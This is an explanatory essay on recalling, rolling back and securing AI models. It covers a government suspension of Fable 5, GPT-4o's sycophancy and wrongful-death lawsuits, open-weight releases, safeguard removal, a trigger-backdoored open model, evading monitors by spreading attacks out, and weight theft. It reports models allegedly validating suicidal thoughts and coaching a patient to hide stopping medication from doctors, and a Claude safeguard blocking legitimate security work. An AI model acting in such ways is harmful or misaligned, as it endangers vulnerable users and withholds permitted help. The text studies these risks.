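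According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. In a blog post with the same title, Simon Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The script used Anthropic's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. The last successful request was just before 9:58 pm, and the next one failed at 9:59 pm.

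Willison lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost it somewhat earlier or later, and the log doesn't show how much of that time Anthropic spent deciding what to do. The error message told users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that was still running.

The administration's stated reason was national security. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get past their safeguards with specially written prompts. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

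Anthropic complied but objected. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had only described a narrow jailbreak verbally. No tester had found a method that worked across a wide range of attacks. The company doubts that anyone can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases of advanced models. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

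Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also judged its safeguards to be very strong. Bove's account of the government's reasons contains no technical detail to weigh against Anthropic's tests.

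The government had a case for acting even without being certain of the danger. A temporary withdrawal kept both options open while the two sides studied the evidence. The economics of option value favours this kind of easily reversed caution. The burden fell on customers, who had almost no warning.

Restoring access took much longer than removing it. On June 26, the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both models returned on July 1, which was 19 days after the order. Anthropic could shut the models down on its own, but it needed the government's consent to restore access.

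Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests. Anthropic trained it to block the technique in the Amazon report, and says that it succeeds more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so users got back a slightly less useful model.

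### When people depend on the model

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers could have built much on it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older model. Users protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

When OpenAI (2026) later announced GPT-4o's retirement, it described two complaints. Some users needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, to another model. Others preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Longer notice would have helped the first group, but people attached to a particular model may mind losing it just as much six months later.

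OpenAI then tried to make the loss easier to bear by giving later models more personality and letting users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. On January 29, 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It did not change the API at that point, so businesses that had built products on GPT-4o could keep using it.

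Even 0.1 percent may be a lot of people. If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, that would be half a million. But waiting until most users had moved let OpenAI complete a withdrawal it previously had to reverse.

A developer with a dangerous model can't wait six months for its users to lose interest. In August 2025, OpenAI could give in to customers' complaints about losing GPT-4o because it had removed the model as part of a product launch, not in response to an emergency. The same customers would have complained just as much if it had removed the model for safety reasons.

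O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing for a rollback or withdrawal before release. Developers and customers can agree on a backup, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Contracts can give the developer the right to make sudden corrections and exempt emergencies from its uptime guarantees. Otherwise, a developer might put a dangerous model back in service to avoid breaking a contract. The developer should also know which customers to call first, since an outage at a mental health service is more urgent than one at a hobbyist's website.

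These preparations cost money and don't remove the competitive pressure to keep a model running. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to make companies willing to use their shutdown powers.

### What users did on the model's advice

Withdrawing a model does not take back any answers that rivals have collected to train their own models, or undo harm that happened inside the company before release. A user who found a software vulnerability with Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 still knew about it on June 13. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, so it may be able to trace such misuse afterwards, but it cannot reverse it.

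The most serious effects may be on people who acted on what a model told them. During the April 2025 episode, according to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI could change the model's later answers, but the rollback came too late to prevent anything this person had already done.

Several families have since sued OpenAI over deaths that they allege GPT-4o caused. The cases also show that a rollback may achieve little if the fault is older than the latest update.

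Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide on April 11, 2025, about two weeks before the faulty update. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports his parents' claim that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. They blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and tendency towards sycophancy, according to Fortune (2025).

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025, a month after the rollback. His parents allege that ChatGPT had encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for several months, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) identifies the model in their complaint as GPT-4o.

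Neither death happened during the four days when the faulty version was in general use. If the families are right, GPT-4o was dangerous to some users both before and after the update. In that case, OpenAI removed an especially bad version and restored one with a less obvious form of the same fault.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed a third case in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan of about 25 days for her to come off her seizure medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. She died on February 12, 2026, one day before OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT.

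If this account is accurate, she was using a model that OpenAI had removed six months earlier and then restored because customers missed it. She might have died even if the model had stayed withdrawn, since another model might have given similar advice. But the case shows that restoring a model because some users depend on it can put other users at risk.

OpenAI called the Wan case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that the company also said newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention. This improvement may well protect future users, but it can't help anyone the old model harmed.

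On October 14, 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions and gave harmful medical advice. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the courts have not established these claims. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would force changes to the product, but none of these can bring back someone who has died.

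### Legal powers to force a withdrawal

Politicians and AI executives were discussing compulsory recalls well before the Fable 5 order. O'Brien and colleagues mention a 2023 US Senate hearing where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others discussed the need for ways to recall dangerous models from the market. Three years later, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a model.

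Under *Article 93* of the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet its legal obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can discuss the problem with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

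Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, this would be more than 9 billion euros. The powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the Commission exercises them through its AI Office.

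The European procedure gives a company more of the explanation Anthropic wanted, but it will probably be slower. The Commission can order mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern. The text does not require this for withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", but Christoph regards withdrawal as the most extreme step in a series that starts with requests for information. He also warns that the AI Office has too few staff for its task. An examination that took months would not have shortened a four-day fault like GPT-4o's.

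A European order might be easier to confine to the people it is meant for, because it would apply to the EU market and developers can already block users by location, as OpenAI once did in Italy. The American order affected users everywhere because nationality is harder to check than location.

### Faults that nobody notices

A developer can use these powers to correct a fault only after someone finds it. GPT-4o's flattery was fairly easy to spot, because a single conversation could reveal it and users posted screenshots. A trial can miss rarer faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such case. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, the model would give dangerous advice in about 1,000 of them daily, to people who don't know about each other.

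Automatic monitoring can help, but the developer has to decide how sensitive to make it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if alarms go off too easily, staff will ignore them, or the system will suspend the model unnecessarily. If the threshold for an alarm is too high, the system misses real incidents. A patient attacker can also spread the steps of an attack over a long period, so no single request looks suspicious. O'Brien and colleagues suggest low thresholds for gentle corrections, such as filtering an answer, and high ones for a shutdown.

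Some harms may never look like incidents. A model could gradually make people worse at a skill, or leave an industry more vulnerable by replacing experienced workers, without any individual answer being wrong. O'Brien and colleagues are unsure whether deployment corrections would be an effective response to such harms. By the time researchers had measured the effect, every version the developer had kept might contribute to it, leaving no safe version to restore.

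### Models that keep learning

A rollback also assumes that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Most language models work this way. A chatbot may remember a user's name by looking up a stored note, but its weights stay the same. A developer can therefore delete a harmful note without changing the model. Replacing the weights doesn't by itself delete what the service has stored about its users, and OpenAI found that such memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

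*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers models whose weights change continuously as people use them. Its example is a coding assistant that learns whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Many programmers who argue with a refusal have legitimate reasons, so the assistant could slowly learn to refuse less often. After six months, it might help with requests it had refused in the developer's tests, even though nobody had attacked it or released an update.

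The developer of a model that keeps learning while in use could save copies of the weights at regular intervals and go back to one if a fault appeared. However, the developer would have to work out when the fault began, and there might be no clear date if the model had changed a little with every conversation. Going back six months would also erase everything useful the model had learned since. If each customer had a separately trained copy, the developer would have to repeat the search for every one.

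The Oxford researchers suggest keeping detailed logs of what a model learns and limiting how far it may drift before it needs retesting. They also propose keeping the parts of the model that hold its safety training separate from the parts that learn, though they consider none of these ideas fully developed. In January 2026, they wrote that continual learning had not yet reached the most advanced models on a large scale.

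## Releasing a model's weights to the public

Nobody can recall published weights once other people have copied them, even if the developer takes down the download page. How much this matters depends on what people can make the model do, which may increase after release, and on what they could have obtained elsewhere.

### Why copies stay out of reach

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. People who download the files can run the model without an internet connection, so the developer never sees their prompts, has no account to suspend and can't tell whether they have passed the files on. They also don't have to install any corrected version the developer publishes.

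Once a model's weights are public, the controls that a developer has over a hosted model are "lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o with its release of gpt-oss-120b's weights in August 2025. By the time the paper was written, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. One company's servers may account for thousands of those downloads, so there are fewer people with a copy than downloads, but still far too many for OpenAI to trace them all.

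A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find out who is breaking it and persuade a court to act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

People fine-tune published weights, merge them with other models, compress them and post the results, so many of the copies in circulation are no longer the developer's model. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper that such versions may lack the original safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They advise companies to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file matches the one the developer published.

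The security firm ProjectDiscovery altered an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba so that it leaked a software project's passwords and keys when its input contained a hidden trigger. A signature would expose a tampered copy to anyone who checked, but it would not help Alibaba remove the copy from the machines of people who didn't check.

### Two attempted recalls

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, explaining that they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then other people had the weights, and they soon posted them on Hugging Face under their own accounts, where the model was still easy to find.

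The company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. The model had been public for almost two years. Software that fetched the weights from Runway's page stopped working until its makers pointed it at one of the many copies, some of which were also on Hugging Face.

Microsoft acted about as fast as a company reasonably can and still failed to end access, so acting quickly helps much less with released weights than with a hosted model. A takedown could work if nobody had downloaded the weights yet, which is plausible for an obscure model but not for one people are waiting for.

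The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that taking a model down still slows its spread, and that the developer can also offer a safer replacement so that the old model goes out of use sooner. Most users want a model that works well and will probably switch, but someone who wanted the old model because of its fault has no reason to. Hugging Face could search for and delete the remaining copies, but Casper and colleagues note that such platforms already struggle to find models that break their rules.

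### How a released model can become more dangerous

Some safeguards, such as filters that check questions and answers, are separate programs that run alongside the model. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out. Others are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that people needed only minutes and a few dozen training examples to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering.

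The institute's 2026 tests suggest that attackers may not need to go to that trouble. The institute was "largely unimpeded by safeguards" when it measured how well recent open models could carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past these refusals. The institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attack code or break into a simulated network.

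After a model's weights are released, other people remove its safeguards and share the modified version, so later users don't have to repeat the work. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards, and thousands for open models in general. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

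People can also weaken safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless customer records may cause it to refuse fewer dangerous requests. The company may not notice, because standard tests often miss the change, Özcan and colleagues warn.

Removing safeguards reveals abilities the model already had on release, and techniques developed later can add to them. Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024. About six months later, researchers showed that roughly 1,000 worked examples could teach an ordinary language model to reason at length before answering, which greatly improved its results on hard problems. Anyone who had kept Meta's weights could try this on them. Tests in July 2024 could not have included the technique because nobody had published it yet.

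Connecting an old model to new tools can also make it more capable. The developer of a hosted model can test it again when new tools or techniques appear and restrict it if the results are worrying. The developer of an open model can run the same tests but can only warn people about the results. Tests before an open release therefore establish only a minimum for what the model will be able to do.

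### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

Since developers can't correct an open model after releasing it, researchers have looked for protections that survive tampering. One is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The research team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI.

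The team searched the training data for suspicious keywords and used a machine-learning classifier to identify what documents were about. They removed the documents the filter flagged and trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. It also removed many harmless documents, but the UK AI Security Institute says the models' general performance did not suffer significantly.

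The team then tried to teach the model the missing knowledge, as an attacker might. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that the protection still worked after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on more than 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. The institute estimates that this made filtering over ten times as effective as defences that developers add after training.

The likely reason is that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the subject was filtered out of the training data, the model never learned it and the attacker has to teach it.

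The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the team gave them a textbook or scientific paper to read, so an attacker with the right documents may not need to fine-tune them. Casper and colleagues add that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle would be collecting the training material, and nobody knows how hard that would be. It is also unclear whether a much larger model would work out some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

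Filtering seems to work best for whole fields of science. It does little to change general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. OpenAI reported that one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because a model that can find a weakness to repair it can usually also exploit it.

In October 2026, Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The claim is hard to judge without knowing the method used. If Moonshot added refusals after training, other people could probably reverse the change. If it removed the knowledge itself, the model may also be worse at defence.

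A second approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer adjusts a finished model so that dangerous abilities are harder to restore through later fine-tuning, for example by simulating attacks during training. The inventors of such methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outsiders attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and many lasted dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

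A team led from the University of Waterloo built TamperBench, a set of tests for comparing defences under the same attacks. Its lead researcher, Saad Hossain, says in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe.

Before releasing a model, a developer can also attack it to see how dangerous it could become. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and then compared it with other models. The altered version did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company considered below its threshold for high risk in both fields. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published it.

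Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. The tests suit an irreversible step because they measure the model as an attacker could modify it, rather than as the developer intends to publish it. They can't anticipate techniques developed in later years, and OpenAI both ran the tests and decided what counted as a pass.

### Releasing in stages

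In a staged release, a developer publishes smaller versions of a model first to gain experience before releasing the full model, which cannot be undone. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the largest version to produce fake text in bulk. It published a version with 124 million weights in February and larger ones in May and August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

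Each of these releases was permanent, but it committed OpenAI to releasing only one size of model. However, the way people use a small model may not show how they will use a large one. Staged release also depends on nobody else publishing the large model first. Two computer science graduates from Brown University published their own version of the full model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released it.

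Hosting the same model before releasing its weights avoids the problem of size. The British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, during the eleven days between its announcement and the release of its weights. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but the company still had four days before the release to act on their findings.

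A hosted trial can miss the dangers that come from altering a model, so Casper and colleagues discuss letting users fine-tune the model on the developer's machines before the developer releases the weights. They suggest that the developer would not block harmful training data at this stage, because it would want to see how people might misuse the released weights.

There are also technical arrangements between hosting and full release:

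- In a split deployment, users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Every answer needs both parts, so the developer can still end access, but the traffic between them slows the model down. Users may also manage to reconstruct the missing part.
- Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure chips, which many smaller companies don't have.
- With homomorphic encryption, users hold an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted for it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about 3 trillion, is at least 30,000 times larger.

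None of these is ready for a leading language model. Özcan and colleagues instead propose a tiered system, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the highest tier, developers might share weights only with verified users for approved purposes. That would reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, though a single leak could make the weights as widely available as an open release would.

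### The case for openness

Some of the best arguments for open weights rest on the fact that nobody can take them back. Fable 5's customers lost the model within five hours because of a government order, and GPT-4o's users lost it because OpenAI decided to retire it. A hospital or laboratory that holds an open model's weights can keep using the same version for as long as it likes. The UK AI Security Institute lists this as a benefit of open weights, along with privacy, since users don't have to send their data to the developer.

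Open weights also allow research that outsiders can't do on a hosted model. Researchers need to inspect and change the weights to study, for example, how a model represents a lie or whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek R1 made such work possible on a model close to the most advanced. *Deep Ignorance* would have been of little use to other researchers if its models had stayed private.

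Defenders sometimes need a model without a supplier's restrictions. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open models for help with the investigation. More accurate safeguards, or special access for security teams, might also have solved the problem.

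More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a similar argument in an open letter that month. They accepted that open models carry real risks but urged governments not to prohibit them, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Several signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA, for instance, sells chips to people who want to run their own models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign.

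Open models also limit what the largest AI companies can charge. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI that got equally far.

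Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open models would most hurt firms that can't afford American prices. It cites an estimate that 80 percent of start-ups using open models rely on Chinese ones. These firms depend heavily on Chinese companies for their next model, but nobody can take back the model they already have.

Supporters of openness argue that we should judge a release by the risk it adds to what people can already do. If a model explains something that is in any textbook, or that ten other published models explain equally well, withholding it protects nobody. This argument seems right for most open models, and treating each small language model as a permanent danger to the public would waste effort.

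Comparing a new model with those already available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, is less reliable as a rule for the most capable models, because each release changes the standard for the next. Özcan and colleagues call this standard "a moving target". If every developer is allowed to publish a model 10 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one available, no single release adds much, but ten releases could multiply the danger by 2.6. A developer could avoid this by comparing its model with a fixed point, such as what an amateur could do with no AI model at all.

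### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against benefits

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates both the harms and benefits of releasing weights in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He estimates that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if such models existed only behind good safeguards.

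Most years would have no such deaths. The average comes mainly from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks open models of this kind would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year on average, so his total implies either an increase nearer 0.3 points or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

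If a life is worth between $1 million and $10 million, the annual loss is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights would bring that much more ordinary economic benefit than hosting the model.

Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, because he is much more worried about AI systems later taking over from humans, which he considers roughly 30 percent likely. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 percent of people on average, or 1.6 billion expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. Open weights would make up for a year's 100,000 deaths if they reduced this number by one part in 16,000. He thinks they could do so by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

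This comparison depends almost entirely on the estimate of the later danger. If that danger is expected to kill 0.02 percent of people instead of 20 percent, open weights would have to remove a sixteenth of it to make up for one year of deaths, which is a large reduction to expect from some extra research.

The research benefit is also disputed. One commenter on Greenblatt's post said that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt answered that people do use models with 70 billion weights, which can come fairly close to the most advanced models. If the commenter is right, developers could preserve most of the benefit by publishing small models and hosting the large ones. Companies could also give outside researchers better access to closed models, which Greenblatt agrees would make open weights much less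 valuable.

Released weights cannot be recalled, even if the first year goes badly, so the deaths would continue every year until defences improved. A yearly figure can hide this. Greenblatt expects the risk to grow as scientists learn more about dangerous viruses. The research benefit probably comes mostly in the first year or two, while the model still resembles the ones that researchers worry about.

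Despite his calculation, Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, which he describes as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain. He would consider it aggressive for a company to decide on its own to make one. But he thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against such releases either. He expects his view to change once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.

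### Whether a release only brings the future forward

On one view, releasing a model's weights is irreversible but its consequences are mostly temporary. Suppose a rival will publish an equally capable model four months after a company decides whether to publish its own. If the company publishes, the public gets such a model four months earlier. The company shouldn't be blamed for everything people do with its model over the next twenty years, because they would have done most of it anyway with the rival's.

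Evidence on timing gives this argument some support. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a closed model from November 2025. The gap had been six to ten months during most of 2025.

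Open models looked weaker when compared with the newest closed ones. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 tests of attack code, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. The British institute warns that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap doesn't show how soon open models will match the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

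Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that open models can look stronger than they are because they perform less well on unfamiliar tasks. His company competes with these models, but he agrees that the gap is shrinking.

These figures show how long it takes for an ability found in a closed model to appear in an open one. To judge what difference a particular open release makes, we need to know instead how long it would have been until somebody else published an equally capable model. For GLM-5.2 that was a month or two, because Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a better model, at the end of July. If Moonshot had not done so, the wait might have been longer, though it is hard to know by how much.

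Releasing a model's weights may help rivals catch up sooner, because they can study its design or train their own models on its answers. If five companies each publish because they are sure one of the others will, all five can be right about their rivals, but together they make the danger arrive sooner. An agreement among them could delay the danger, even though no company could do so alone.

A delay of a few months before an open model matches a closed one can be useful, because companies can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with the open one. Suppose companies repair half of the remaining weaknesses every two months. About 9 percent would remain if the open model arrived after seven months, and 25 percent if it arrived after four. Real repairs don't follow such a neat curve, but shortening the gap from seven months to four could still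 leave attackers with almost three times as many targets.

### Old models keep their abilities

A published model's ability to do harm stays the same when better models overtake it, and can grow with new techniques. GLM-5.2 may look weak beside the models of 2028, but it will still be able to do everything it could do in June 2026. The harm from an old model falls only if defences improve, so a clinic that has not updated its computers since June 2026 will be no safer from GLM-5.2 in 2028.

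The same is true of Kimi K3. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and NIST concludes that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker would have about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The simulation had no defenders, and on a real network a few failed attempts might set off an alarm, depending on the network's owner. More people will probably be able to run K3 over time, since the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends are likely to become cheaper.

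Closed models give some idea of what defenders should prepare for. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and that no human defenders were watching the network.

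OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. If the past gap of four to seven months applied to this ability too, an open model would have it between January and April 2027, though that estimate may well prove too early. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already told organisations to reconsider their risks, and a company that waits for the open model to appear will lose time it could have used to prepare.

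In computer security, a software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of machines within days, after which the information in an old model about that flaw is nearly useless. Human bodies cannot be updated this way. Greenblatt thinks that better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from later models that help experts design new weapons. Until companies and governments put defences of this kind in place, a published model that can teach someone to make a pathogen will remain about as dangerous as when it was released.

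## Theft of weights and copying a model through its answers

A developer that never publishes its model's weights can still have them stolen. A customer can also copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Shutting down the service afterward doesn't recover the stolen weights or the answers the customer has already collected.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

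A thief who steals a finished model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. The filters, monitoring and limits on use that the developer applies on its own servers no longer protect against misuse. The model may still be trained to refuse some requests, but a thief can remove this training with little effort, as with published models. If the thief takes an early checkpoint, the developer may not have added this training yet.

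Stolen weights also make it easier to attack the version the developer still hosts. Without the weights, an attacker has to try one prompt after another against the hosted model's safeguards, and the developer may ban the account before anything works. Someone with the weights can search automatically and in private for prompts that get past the safeguards, then send only those that worked on the stolen copy to the developer's servers.

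The thief still needs computing power. A small gang might struggle to assemble the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, whereas a government could run many copies of a model that size. The thief also doesn't get later versions, or the software that lets the model browse the web, run code or work on a task for hours. Engineers can replace most of this software, so its absence would probably delay a well-funded thief by weeks or months.

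The table compares a secret theft with an open release.

| | Open release | Secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Anyone who wants them | One group at first |
| What they intend | Mostly harmless uses | Espionage, crime or competition |
| Whether the public knows | Yes, from the first day | Usually not |
| Whether defenders can prepare | Yes, by testing the same files | Only if the owner finds out and warns them |
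| Whether the owner knows | Yes | Perhaps not for months, or ever |

Whether theft or open release is worse depends on the danger. If the worry is that one amateur in a million will try to make a pathogen, open release is worse, because a spy agency has no reason to share a stolen model with amateurs. For hacking, theft may be worse, because the thief can take the developer's strongest model, perhaps before its release, while open models are months behind. The targets also don't know that they need to strengthen their defenses quickly.

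A theft can also turn into an open release if the thief posts the files. The model then reaches as many people as it would through a deliberate release, but nobody has tested whether it was safe to publish.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

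Meta asked GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Within days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop, so a lack of computing power stopped few people from using a model of that size.

In June 2023, two US senators warned Meta that criminals could use the leaked LLaMA model for fraud, spam and malware. Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, the following month. There is little public evidence that the leak did much damage, probably because people could already use better models online. A model stolen in 2026 would be far more capable, so LLaMA's example is not very reassuring. The LLaMA leak was also public from the start, so Meta and everyone else knew about it, whereas a spy would have kept the theft secret.

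### How well developers guard their weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown flaws in software. They defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the level before it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
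| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
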